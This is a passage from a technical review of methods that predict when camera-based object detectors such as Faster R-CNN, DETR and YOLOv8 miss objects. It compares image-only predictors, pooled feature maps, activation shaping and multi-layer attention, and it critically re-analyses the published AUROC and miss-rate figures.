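Yang and colleagues' best reply is their results on nuScenes and GTA92, which the predictor never saw in training. They argue that the gains on these datasets show that the learned features are representative and reflect SSD's behaviour. They also compare these gains with those of Ramanagopal and colleagues, whose method improved the F1 score on KITTI tracking by between 0.9 and 4.2 points, depending on the detector. The datasets differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

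The reply doesn't answer the objection either, because an ordinary detector trained on KITTI would also have learned more about street scenes than SSD has, and would probably find some extra cars in nuScenes. The fall from 40 points to 8 and 5 would be expected if much of the original gain came from training on KITTI images, but it could also mean that SSD's failures on nuScenes follow a different pattern. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

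The objection also has a practical version. To label the missed cars, somebody has to draw a box around every car in the training images, and those boxes are what is needed to retrain the detector. Retraining is the natural first step for anyone who can do it, so Yang and colleagues' method is more useful to someone who has to use a detector as it is.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated a general form of this objection, which is that if a network can predict a system's failures, the system could have been trained better. They reply that some vision systems don't learn at all, and that a failure predictor may use features that are difficult to build into the original system. They add that when a system has a huge number of possible outputs, knowing that its answer is wrong gives little information about the right one. This last point is a good defence of predictors that give one score per image,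 since a warning that a detector has probably missed something doesn't identify the object or its location. But it doesn't help Yang and colleagues, because a box labelled "missed car" provides both and so gives the right answer.

For classifiers that output probabilities, *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) formally links the success of a separate failure predictor to errors in the classifier's calibration. As *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the result, the predictor can substantially outperform the classifier's own estimate of its error only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong by a similar amount, in a way the predictor can detect.

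Suppose that a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 images and is right on 900 of them. Its confidence is accurate overall, but if it is right on 760 of 800 daytime images and only 140 of 200 night images, its true accuracy is 95% by day and 70% by night. A failure predictor that can recognise night images will predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. Knowing whether an image was taken at night could also be used to correct that confidence to 0.95 by day and 0.7 by night, though the classifier's answers would stay the same. A failure predictor can therefore be useful even when it offers no way of getting more answers right. This result carries over only loosely to missed objects, because a detector's final list contains no probability for an object it didn't report.

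### Adding the detector's output to the image

An intermediate design gives the predictor both the image and the detector's output but still treats the detector as a black box. In *Automated Failure Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, Yan, Achkar and colleagues built one for a traffic-monitoring company to reduce how much video people had to check by hand. Their vehicle detector outputs a map of how likely each part of the image is to show a vehicle, instead of boxes.

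The method resizes the image and the detector's map to 144 by 96 pixels and adds the map to the image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. A small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers then estimates the F1 score that the map would get in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with human annotations. The score falls when the detector misses vehicles and when it reports vehicles that aren't there.

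Yan and colleagues trained the network on 8,196 video frames and tested it on 1,696. The correlation between the estimated and true F1 was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the probability threshold for counting a pixel as a vehicle, and the mean error was 0.06. In a blurred night scene with bright lights, where the detector reported several false vehicles, the true F1 was 0.34 and the estimate was 0.36.

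These are good results, but the mean error makes the method look better than it is. With the stricter probability threshold, most true scores were close to 0.8, so a constant guess of 0.8 would often have been nearly right. The network was also slightly overconfident on frames with a low true F1, the ones a failure predictor most needs to catch. Yan and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such frames.

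A predictor that also receives the detector's output can respond to what the detector did. If the detector finds every vehicle in a difficult scene, the map shows this, whereas an image-only predictor would still score the scene by its difficulty. But to detect that a vehicle is missing from the map, the network has to recognise the vehicle in the image, so the second-detector objection applies here too. The objection is weaker here because the network outputs only a score and can also use cues such as darkness or a patchy map.

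### Image-only predictors since 2025

Recent image-only work has focused on image quality. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, took 5,000 COCO photographs and made 250 degraded copies of each, using fog, snow, darkness, motion blur, noise and other effects at five levels of severity. They ran 20 object detectors on the copies and scored each copy by how well the detections matched both the true boxes and the detections on the original photograph. They trained a network to predict the average score across the 20 detectors from the degraded image alone.

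The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. Measures of image quality designed to match human judgement reached at most 0.53, and the best of those that work without the undegraded original reached 0.46. A standard network trained on the same scores reached 0.80 without the special design, so most of the improvement comes from training on the detectors' results.

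Wang and colleagues also tested how far detectors agree by repeatedly splitting the 20 detectors into a large and a small group and comparing the scores the two groups gave to the same images. The rank correlation was about 0.96, which supports the premise that difficulty is visible in the image and, to a large extent, common to different detectors. The result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that SSD and RRC miss different objects, because averaging over a group hides differences between individual detectors, and severe fog or noise makes an image hard for all of them. However, all the degradations were artificial, and a network can do well on this test largely by estimating how severe they are, which would not help it predict failures with other causes, such as a van hiding half of a pedestrian in clear weather.

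Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, use image quality to adjust the detector instead of raising an alarm. They compute 12 simple measures for each image, including brightness, contrast and sharpness. A normalizing flow, a network that learns how likely different combinations of values are, then compares these measures with those of the detector's training images. The result is a log-likelihood L, which is low when the image quality is unusual. The detector's confidence threshold for that image is

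threshold = ½ + ½ tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)), with a maximum of 0.7.

An image with an L of 33 gets a threshold of 0.5, and one with an L of 30 gets about 0.29. The detector therefore reports lower-confidence candidates when the image looks unlike its training data. With YOLOv11 as a pedestrian detector, replacing a fixed threshold of 0.7 with this adaptive one raised average recall per image from 0.428 to 0.474 and lowered average precision per image only from 0.996 to 0.984.

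However, lowering the threshold raises recall on almost any image, and this method lowers it for many. The value of 33 is roughly the median for the training images, and any image with an L below about 35.8 gets a threshold under 0.7, so the method lowers the threshold for more than half of ordinary images. A fairer comparison would use a fixed threshold that gives the same precision. Kees and colleagues show that YOLOv11 tends to miss more pedestrians in images with a low L, which is useful evidence that unusual image quality and missed objects are correlated. But their monitor doesn't learn from the detector's failures, so it is closer to OOD detection than to failure prediction.

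Neither of these methods learns which ordinary images cause a particular detector to miss objects. Recent predictors of missed objects mostly use the detector's internal features, an approach that Keser and Knoll call "more recent and promising". Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, compare those features with the embeddings of a general-purpose vision model. Some evidence supports this approach even where image quality is the main problem. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that features aligned with the detector's task and trained to reflect types of degradation separated clean from degraded images better than estimates of perceptual quality did. However, that test measured how well the features identify degraded images, not how well they predict detector failures.

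## Reading the detector's last feature map

A predictor that has only the image must estimate how the detector will respond to it. The detector's feature maps contain that response before the head discards any of it. This matters most for missed objects, which have no confidence score. If the head classified a pedestrian as background, the pedestrian's activations are still in the maps. Using the maps also adds little computation, because the detector already produces them.

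The main drawback is that the predictor needs access to the detector's internals. In their 2024 paper, Yatbaz and colleagues state that their predictor needs the backbone's activations at run time, although it needs no other knowledge of how the detector works. A company that buys a camera unit with a built-in detector may receive only the boxes. The predictor is also tied to one version of the detector. After the detector is retrained, a channel that used to respond to wheels may respond to something else, so the predictor must be retrained on new fault labels. Finally, if the backbone has lost the faint outline of a pedestrian, no predictor can recover it from the maps, whereas a network that works from the image still has the pixels.

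### Regions that respond without a detection

The most direct way to use the maps is to search them for the missed object. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, did this for traffic signs. They had observed that when their detector, a version of SSD, missed a sign, its feature maps usually still contained strongly activated ("excited") regions, some of them where the sign was. Their system works in four steps:

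1. It takes one of the detector's feature maps and keeps the highest activation across all channels at each cell. The result is a single picture of where the detector responded.
2. It applies a threshold to this picture and draws a box around each excited region, leaving out the areas where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. It stacks 33 of the detector's feature maps, which have 4,640 channels in total, and takes the highest activation inside the region for each channel.
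4. A small fully connected network uses these 4,640 numbers to classify the region as a missed sign or an "imposter", a region excited by something else.

For training, a region counts as a missed sign if its IoU with a real sign is at least 0.5.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold, a simpler approach, worked badly. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in the Belgian test images, 50% when Rahman and colleagues added artificial rain, and 60% when they added artificial fog. To bring the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog, the detector would have had to accept every candidate box.

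When the second network's threshold was set to catch 80% of the missed signs, 90% of its alarms were correct on the normal Belgian images, 77% on the foggy Belgian ones, and 91% on German images, which neither network had been trained on. A separate image classifier, trained on the boxes that the detector had rejected, reached 49% on the normal Belgian images. This result favours the feature maps, but the comparison is not exact because the two methods start from different candidates, so the 80% may not refer to the same signs.

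The 80% also leaves out missed signs that excite no region, because Rahman and colleagues calculate recall over excited regions. Suppose the detector misses 100 signs and 70 of them produce a region that overlaps the sign well enough. Catching 80% of those regions means catching 56 of the 100 signs. They say that missed signs leave excited regions "most of the time" but give no figure, so the true recall is unknown. The method can't catch a sign that is too small, dark or unusual for the backbone to respond to, however good the classifier is.

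The second-detector objection applies here too. A classifier that finds missed signs in the detector's own features is close to an extra detection head, and its output could be added to the list of detections.

### Three numbers per channel

A predictor that gives one score for the whole image doesn't require the missed object to activate a region of the map, because it can use the rest of the map as evidence of a difficult scene. But the map is large. For the earlier 1,280 by 720 pixel photograph, ResNet-50's last map has 920 cells and 2,048 channels, or nearly 1.9 million numbers, while a failure predictor may have only a thousand or so images to learn from.

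Rahman and colleagues (2020) therefore pool each channel of the last map. If f(x, y) is the activation at one cell of a channel, and the map is W cells wide and H cells high, the three pooled values for that channel are:

- mean: m = Σ f(x, y) / (W × H)
- maximum: M = the largest f(x, y)
- standard deviation: s = √( Σ (f(x, y) − m)² / (W × H) )

A channel with ten cells and activations of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 has a mean of 1.2, a maximum of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.29. Joining the three values for every channel gives 6,144 numbers for ResNet-50 and 1,536 for ResNet-18, whose last map has 512 channels. A fully connected network turns these numbers into the probability of a failure.

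Pooling discards all information about position, so shuffling the cells of a channel would change none of the three values. It also obscures small objects, more in some of these values than in others. Suppose a missed pedestrian raises three of a channel's 920 cells to 5 and the rest are 0. The mean is then only 0.016, but the standard deviation is about 0.29 and the maximum is 5, so the maximum reflects the pedestrian most strongly. However, if another pedestrian, whom the detector did find, raises the same channel to 8, the maximum is 8 with or without the missed one. In a busy street, the pooled values therefore probably contain little direct evidence of a missed object, and the predictor has to rely on the general character of the scene as the detector encoded it.

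### How much the detector's own features add

Rahman and colleagues compared the pooled values with several alternatives. Two came from the detector's output: the number of boxes with a confidence above 0.5, and the mean confidence of those boxes. Two others came from separate networks of the same type as the backbone. One had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other had learned to recognise kinds of places from a collection called Places365. Neither had any connection to the detector, so predictors built on them count as image-only in the strict sense. The detector was always Faster R-CNN, and these are the AUROCs when the training and test images came from the same dataset:

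| Features | KITTI, ResNet-18 | KITTI, ResNet-50 | BDD100K, ResNet-18 | BDD100K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of confident boxes | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| Mean confidence | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| ImageNet network | 0.851 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.734 |
| Places365 network | 0.799 | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| Last map, mean only | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| Last map, mean, maximum and deviation | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

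The detector's own features gave a higher AUROC than the best separate network in all four columns, by 0.05 to 0.07 in three of them and by 0.015 on KITTI with ResNet-50. The KITTI margin is weak evidence, because leaving out the maximum in the same column raised the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.855, so changes of about 0.01 in either direction may be chance.

Pooling also accounts for part of the margin. Rahman and colleagues used only mean pooling for the separate networks, so the fair comparison is with the mean of the detector's last map. On KITTI, this halves the advantage with ResNet-18, from 0.051 to 0.025, and puts the ImageNet network slightly ahead with ResNet-50. On BDD100K, the detector's features keep a lead of 0.03 or more over both separate networks, which is the best evidence in the table that using them improves prediction. Even there, a network unrelated to the detector achieved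 most of the same performance, which fits the idea that much of what these predictors learn is how difficult the scene is.

The comparison with the detector's output is less informative than it looks, because reversing the score, so that few boxes predict failure, turns an AUROC of 0.110 into 0.890. That is higher than any feature in that column achieved. For ResNet-18 the reversed count would score 0.872, against 0.902 for the pooled map. Rahman and colleagues had assumed that crowded scenes cause failures and evidently fixed the direction in advance, whereas a classifier trained on the count would have learned the right direction from its training images. On KITTI the pooled features may do little more than estimate how many objects the detector found. On BDD100K they clearly do more, since the reversed count reaches only about 0.63.

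Some evidence goes against this reading of the KITTI result. In 2024, Yatbaz and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the number of boxes, their sizes and confidences, and a few simple measures of the image. On KITTI, it reached only 0.60 for FCOS and 0.57 for Faster R-CNN. However, they defined faults by a fixed mAP threshold instead of a percentile, which could make the box count less useful. They also report that the classifier put most images in one class, so it may have trained badly.

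A high AUROC didn't guarantee a high recall. At the threshold Rahman and colleagues used, the full set of pooled values caught 59% and 66% of the failures on KITTI and 55% and 52% on BDD100K. They don't give the false-alarm rate at that threshold. The ranking was still useful. When they kept only the images with the lowest failure scores, the detector's mAP on those images was higher, and it fell gradually as they included more images.

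### Activation shaping

Activation shaping simplifies the map by removing weak activations, but keeps the positions that pooling discards. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to recognise images unlike a classifier's training data. It removes a large share of a late layer's activations, for example 90%, and simplifies or slightly adjusts the rest. This separated familiar from unfamiliar images better and hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. In 2023, Yatbaz and colleagues applied the method to failure prediction, on the theory that the raw activations contain misleading detail.

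The first step sets every activation below the p-th percentile to zero. The percentile is computed from the image's own activations, so the cut-off is different for each image. In the pooling example, the ten activations add up to 12. If p is 80, only the 4 and the 3 remain, and they add up to 7. The second step treats the remaining activations in one of three ways.

- **Keep.** The survivors stay as they are, at 4 and 3.
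- **Equalise.** Every survivor gets the same value, the original sum divided by the number of survivors. Here that is 12 / 2, so both become 6.
- **Rescale.** Every survivor is multiplied by the exponential of the original sum divided by the remaining sum. Here the factor is exp(12/7), or about 5.55, and the survivors become 22.2 and 16.7.

Shaping could help the second network by removing low activations across road, sky and buildings, which may well be noise, so that it has fewer irrelevant patterns to learn. But an object that the detector misses has often produced only a weak response, and shaping could remove that too. In the example, it removes the activation of 2 even if that came from a half-hidden cyclist. Shaping can also have no effect. Backbones such as ResNet set negative activations to zero, and if more than p per cent of a map is already zero, the percentile is zero and shaping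 removes nothing.

The shaped map goes into a second network, a ResNet-18 followed by fully connected layers. This network applies its own convolutions to the map, much as it would to an image with many colour channels, and outputs the probability that the frame is a fault case. Because the map keeps its spatial layout, the network can learn patterns that pooling destroys, such as a strong response surrounded by empty cells.

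Keeping the grid makes the predictor's input larger and slower to prepare. Yatbaz and colleagues measured an input of 7.9 megabytes per image with the grid, compared with 0.029 megabytes for the pooled statistics. Preparing the shaped map took 75 milliseconds, while pooling took 8. A camera that records 10 frames a second leaves only 100 milliseconds to process each frame.

Of the three treatments, leaving the surviving activations unchanged worked best. Yatbaz and colleagues dropped the equalising version because it put most images into a single class. Rescaling gave erratic results. On KITTI, as p varied between 70 and 90, its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 and the share of fault cases it missed ranged from 1% to 71%. They suggest that a network that learns patterns benefits from the activations' original scale, whereas the out-of-distribution method used the activations to compute a single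 score. The exponential may also contribute to the erratic results, because it turns a ratio of 1.5 between the two sums into a factor of 4.5 and a ratio of 3 into a factor of 20, so the scale can jump from one image to the next.

### Results for three detectors

The 2024 paper by Yatbaz and colleagues is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, a fast one-stage detector that is popular in practice, with an mAP below 0.5 as the fault rule throughout. "Raw" is the same ResNet-18 predictor without shaping, and "pooled" is a re-implementation of the 2020 method:

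| Dataset and detector | AUROC: raw | shaped | pooled | Missed faults: raw | shaped | pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, FCOS | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.837 | 24% | 11% | 20% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.825 | 24% | 17% | 35% |
| BDD100K, YOLOv8 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.769 | 23% | 33% | 32% |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.832 | 37% | 49% | 32% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 37% | 36% | 43% |
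| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.856 | 0.920 | 0.901 | 31% | 8% | 21% |

Shaping raised the AUROC in all six rows, though by less than 0.01 in two of them. The pooled statistics scored higher than shaping in three rows. For FCOS on BDD100K, pooling had an AUROC of 0.837 and shaping 0.810. This reverses the order in the 2023 comparison, which appears to have mixed two detectors.

Yatbaz and colleagues nevertheless prefer the shaped map because it misses fewer faults on BDD100K, which they consider most important for safety. This argument is weak for two reasons. First, the number of missed faults depends on the operating threshold. For FCOS on BDD100K, the shaped map missed 11% of faults and the raw map 24%, yet their F1 scores, averaged over fault cases and fault-free frames, were almost equal. If about half of the frames were fault cases, these figures imply that the shaped map flagged about 40% of the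 fault-free frames and the raw map about 27%. Much of the improvement thus came from raising more alarms, which could also be done with the raw map by lowering its threshold.

The second is the choice of percentile. They tried five values of p on FCOS and kept the best one for each dataset, 75 for BDD100K and 90 for KITTI. They chose these values using the same results that appear in the final comparison. On BDD100K, the shaped map missed 11% of faults at the 75th percentile but between 23% and 35% at the other four, which is no better on the whole than the raw map's 24%. The AUROC gain depends less on the percentile, since all five values beat the raw map on both datasets.

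On KITTI, the published missed-fault rates also correspond to very few fault cases, 98 for FCOS and 107 for Faster R-CNN. For Faster R-CNN, the shaped map misses 36% of faults and the raw map 37%, a difference of two images. With 107 fault cases among some 1,500 test images, an AUROC near 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.025, which is larger than the 0.015 gap between the two maps' AUROCs. The uncertainty about the gap itself is probably somewhat smaller because both predictors were graded on the same images, but one test split can't settle a difference of that size.

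The strongest evidence for shaping comes from YOLOv8 on KITTI, where the AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.920 and missed faults fell from 31% to 8%. The percentile had been chosen for a different detector with a different backbone, so this gain is less likely to be the result of a lucky choice. On BDD100K, though, shaping brought almost no gain for the same detector and increased the number of missed faults.

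A few example frames suggest what the shaped map fails to show. In one KITTI street scene, FCOS and YOLOv8 each missed a distant person close to other, correctly detected objects, and the predictor did not flag the frame in either case. In another, Faster R-CNN missed people in badly lit parts of the street, and the predictor again did not flag the frame. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that misses in dark areas have little influence on their predictor. These examples are only anecdotal, but one would expect such misses to leave the weakest traces.

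The pooled statistics also kept some of their predictive value on a dataset the predictors hadn't been trained on, while predictors using the raw or shaped maps mostly fell to around chance.

### The 2026 re-test

Keser and Knoll tested the raw and shaped maps again as baselines for *LFA*, their own method, which combines several layers. They used Faster R-CNN and DETR, a detector based on the transformer architecture, with the any-missed-object rule. Most of the benefit of shaping disappeared:

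| Dataset and detector | AUROC: raw | shaped | Missed faults: raw | shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.887 | 6% | 6% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.772 | 20% | 46% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.774 | 0.770 | 33% | 39% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.699 | 4% | 7% |

The raw map has the higher AUROC in three rows and is practically level in the fourth, and it never misses more faults than the shaped map. The most striking miss rates, 20% against 46% for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, exaggerate the difference because the two predictors used different alarm thresholds. The 2024 figures exaggerated it in the other direction for the same reason. The F1 scores imply that 54% of the raw predictor's alarms were right and 63% of the shaped predictor's, so the shaped predictor used a stricter threshold. The AUROCs are a better comparison, and they are close, at 0.793 and 0.772.

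The fault rule is one plausible cause of the reversal. For a frame's mAP to fall below 0.5, the detector usually has to miss a large share of the objects in one class or make several errors, and such failures could well change the strong activations that shaping keeps. Under the any-missed-object rule, missing one faint, distant car makes the frame a fault case, and pruning is likely to remove whatever activation that car caused. A result from Yatbaz and colleagues is consistent with this. When they raised the mAP threshold for YOLOv8 from 0.4 to 0.7, so that frames with milder errors also became fault cases, the shaped map's AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.638 on KITTI and from 0.865 to 0.750 on BDD100K. But they ran this test only on the shaped map, and the raw map's AUROC might have fallen just as far because mild errors are harder to predict.

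Other differences between the two studies could matter as much:

- Keser and Knoll reused the percentiles from 2024, which suited FCOS and the mAP rule. A different percentile might have worked better with the new labels.
- They trained all the baselines with the same settings, whereas Yatbaz and colleagues had tuned the batch size, learning rate and loss function for each method.
- The second network may not be the same. In one place, *LFA* describes both baselines as averaging each channel of the last map, and in another it describes them as feeding the whole map to a ResNet-18. If the averaging version produced the results, the re-test removed the layout that shaping was meant to preserve.

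Training raw and shaped predictors on the same detector's failures, under both fault rules and with several random splits, would distinguish between these explanations, but neither study did this. Until someone does, there is little reason to expect shaping to improve a new failure predictor. Its gains in 2024 look more like a result of particular settings than of a general property of feature maps.

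The re-test also did not cover pooling with the mean, maximum and standard deviation, which had the best AUROC in half of the 2024 comparisons. Keser and Knoll include a baseline that they attribute to the 2020 paper and abbreviate to "SF", but they describe it as using the detector's confidence scores. In the 2024 paper, "SF" stands for "statistical features", the pooled values. For camera-based detectors, pooling, the simplest way of reading the last map, has therefore still not been compared directly with using the full map under a missed-object rule. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues went back to per-channel statistics because processing full maps from several successive frames would have taken too much computation. They added the 5th and 95th percentiles to the original three statistics.

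## Combining several layers of the detector

A detector computes several feature maps before it predicts boxes, and an earlier map may contain clearer signs of a missed object than the last one. Keser and Knoll based *LFA* (Layer Feature Attention) on this idea. It uses the maps from all four stages of the backbone and learns how much weight to give each.

### What each stage retains of a small pedestrian

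Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected activations back onto the image to show which structures in a patch stimulate a particular feature map. The middle maps usually respond to small parts, such as a shoe or a headlight, which fall between the edges of the early maps and the larger structures of the late ones. For a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 75 high in the 1,280 by 720 pixel photograph, the four stages of ResNet-50 compare as follows:

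| Stage | Grid | Channels | Cells the pedestrian covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 × 180 | 256 | about 8 × 19 |
| 2 | 160 × 90 | 512 | about 4 × 9 |
| 3 | 80 × 45 | 1,024 | about 2 × 5 |
| 4 | 40 × 23 | 2,048 | about 1 × 2 |

In the first map the pedestrian covers about 150 cells, but the edges of legs look much like those of a fence. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (2016) calls such high-resolution maps "semantically weak", meaning they carry little information about what an object is. The channels of the last map are more specific, but the pedestrian covers only about two of its cells. Each of those cells also responds to a wide area around it, so a van next to the pedestrian can mask the response to the pedestrian. The clearest trace of the pedestrian may therefore be in the second or third map, where the pedestrian still covers several cells and some channels already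 respond to parts of a body.

The detector can miss a large object in a different way. If a person close to the car is bent over a bicycle, the middle maps may respond strongly to the arms and legs while the last map shows nothing typical of a person. This mismatch is a possible sign of a miss, and a predictor that uses only one map can't detect it.

The choice of layers also depends on which maps the detector uses. The version of Faster R-CNN that Keser and Knoll tested has a feature pyramid, so its head draws on all four stages and finds small objects mainly in the finer maps. A predictor limited to the last backbone map lacks much of the information available to the head. DETR, the other detector they tested, passes only the last map to its transformer. Earlier maps should therefore help more in predicting Faster R-CNN's failures than DETR's.

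### How Layer Feature Attention works

*LFA* treats each stage as one item in a short sequence and processes the sequence with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use.

1. **Average.** It averages each channel over its whole grid. This gives one vector per stage, f₁ to f₄, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.
2. **Project.** A learned matrix W and offset b for each stage convert these vectors to a common length: zᵢ = LN(Wᵢfᵢ + bᵢ). LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread.
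3. **Add a classification token.** The token z₀ is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and collects information from the four stages. *LFA* also adds a learned vector eᵢ to each item to mark which stage it came from: Z = [z₀, z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄] + [e₀, e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄].
4. **Mix.** One transformer block updates the five vectors in two steps. Self-attention (SA) adds to each vector a weighted mixture of all five: Z′ = Z + SA(LN(Z)). A small feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each vector separately: Z″ = Z′ + FFN(LN(Z′)).
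5. **Classify.** A two-layer network takes the updated token and outputs two numbers, one for "error" and one for "no error".

The mixture weights come from comparing a query vector q, computed from the token, with five key vectors, one computed from each item. The weights are softmax(qKᵀ / √d), where K contains the five keys and d is the number of entries in each key. For example, if the values of qKᵀ / √d are 0 for the token itself and −2, 2, 1 and 1 for the four stages, the weights are 0.07, 0.01, 0.53, 0.19 and 0.19, so the second stage contributes most. The actual block runs several such comparisons ("heads") in parallel. The weights are computed separately for each image, so *LFA* can in principle rely on different stages in different scenes.

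The whole predictor has 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth of the 11.2 million that Keser and Knoll report for the ResNet-18 used in the last-layer methods.

The averaging in the first step weakens the argument from small objects. The pedestrian covers about 0.24% of the photograph, and therefore about 0.24% of the cells in every map, so averaging over the whole grid dilutes its activations equally at every stage. The early and middle stages can still help, because their channels respond to different patterns and the pedestrian may activate some of them more strongly. But *LFA* can't use the main advantage of an early map over a late one, which is its extra detail about where things are.

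### Results with DETR and Faster R-CNN

Under the any-missed-object rule, Keser and Knoll compare *LFA* with a predictor that uses the last map without shaping and with a classifier trained on the detector's confidence scores:

| Dataset and detector | AUROC: scores | last map | LFA | F1: last map | LFA | Missed faults: last map | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.876 | 6% | 21% |
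| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 0.648 | 0.700 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.775 | 0.878 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 4% | 3% |

*LFA* has the highest AUROC in all four rows, but its lead varies a lot. On BDD100K, it beats the classifier that uses only the confidence scores by 0.007 for DETR and 0.016 for Faster R-CNN, so four stages of internal features added little there to what the detector's output already contained.

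The expected difference between the two detectors appears on only one dataset. On KITTI, *LFA* improves on the last map by 0.049 for Faster R-CNN and 0.021 for DETR. On BDD100K, the order reverses, with gains of 0.019 for Faster R-CNN and 0.030 for DETR.

The Faster R-CNN row on KITTI gives the clearest comparison because both predictors missed the same share of faults. The test set has about 1,496 images, and all the missed-fault rates that Keser and Knoll give for this detector correspond to whole numbers of images if 528 of them are fault cases. On that count, each predictor caught 423 faults. The F1 scores imply that the last-map predictor also raised false alarms on 355 fault-free images (37%) and *LFA* on 258 (27%). *LFA* therefore had the same recall with about a quarter fewer false alarms, which is a real improvement if a single training run is representative.

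### More layers or attention?

This gain has at least two possible sources, the additional maps and the attention that weights them. Keser and Knoll separate them by testing two versions without attention, using Faster R-CNN on KITTI. One version averages the four projected vectors with equal weights, and the other concatenates the stages' features before classifying them.

| Predictor | AUROC | F1 | Missed faults |
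|---|---|---|---|
| Last map only | 0.793 | 0.648 | 20% |
| Four stages, equal weights | 0.820 | 0.700 | 28% |
| Four stages, joined | 0.821 | 0.703 | 27% |
| Four stages with attention (LFA) | 0.842 | 0.700 | 20% |

Using several stages without attention raises AUROC by 0.027, and adding attention raises it by roughly another 0.021. With 528 fault cases, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.012. The total gain of 0.049 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for each part separately is weaker. Keser and Knoll also report no repeated runs, which would show how much the scores vary with the random start.

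They conclude that attention is essential for reducing missed faults, since the miss rate falls from about 28% to 20%. The F1 scores suggest that much of that fall came from *LFA*'s more sensitive threshold. *LFA* caught 42 more fault cases than the equal-weights version, but it also raised 78 more false alarms (258 against 180). Lowering the threshold of the equal-weights version would also catch more faults, though its lower AUROC suggests that it might raise more false alarms than *LFA* to catch as many.

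The first part of the gain, from 0.793 to 0.820, is also hard to interpret because the descriptions of the last-map baseline conflict. If the baseline was a ResNet-18 working on the full grid, the two models differ in both the number of stages and the type of network. Training *LFA* with only its fourth stage would be the right control, because it would remove only the earlier maps and keep the projection, the token and the transformer block the same.

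### The contrary result for DETR on KITTI

For DETR on KITTI, *LFA* has a higher AUROC than the last-map predictor but misses 21% of the fault cases, compared with 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR's accuracy, which they say leaves few error frames and very imbalanced labels. If F1 refers to the error class, as their definitions suggest, their scores are evidence against this explanation.

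The last-map predictor has a missed-fault rate of 0.0595, so its recall R is 0.9405. Its F1 is 0.9517, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision. Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.9517 × 0.9405 / (1.8810 − 0.9517) ≈ 0.963.

So about 96% of its alarms were right. Now let s be the share of all frames that are fault cases. Correct alarms make up 0.9405s of all frames, and at this precision the false alarms make up about 0.036s. Dividing by the share of fault-free frames gives the false-alarm rate:

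false-alarm rate = 0.036s / (1 − s).

AUROC sets a lower limit on this rate. Every fault case that the predictor flags has a higher failure score than every fault-free frame that it passes, so all of those pairs are in the right order. AUROC must therefore be at least recall × (1 − false-alarm rate). With an AUROC of 0.8908, the false-alarm rate can't be below 1 − 0.8908 / 0.9405, or about 0.053. Then

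0.036s / (1 − s) ≥ 0.053, so s ≥ 0.59.

At least about 59% of the frames are fault cases, and the true share is probably much higher. The 59% bound assumes that the predictor gets every remaining pair wrong. If it does no worse than chance among the frames it flags and among those it passes, the same calculation gives at least 81%. The share for Faster R-CNN on KITTI was only about 35%, so DETR must have missed objects in far more frames, which is hard to reconcile with the high accuracy that Keser and Knoll describe.

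Their explanation could still hold if the DETR scores were computed with fault-free frames as the positive class, which would mean that error frames are a minority. But then the 6% and 21% would be false-alarm rates, and the missed-fault rates for DETR would be unknown.

If the scores mean what they appear to mean, a difference in thresholds is enough to explain the result. *LFA*'s precision works out at 98%, and the last-map predictor raised about 2.7 times as many false alarms, whatever the share of fault cases. On BDD100K, by contrast, *LFA* catches more of DETR's failures but has lower precision than the last-map predictor (89% against 93%). Neither pair of missed-fault rates is much help in judging which predictor is better until both run at the same false-alarm rate.

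### Do the attention weights explain failures?

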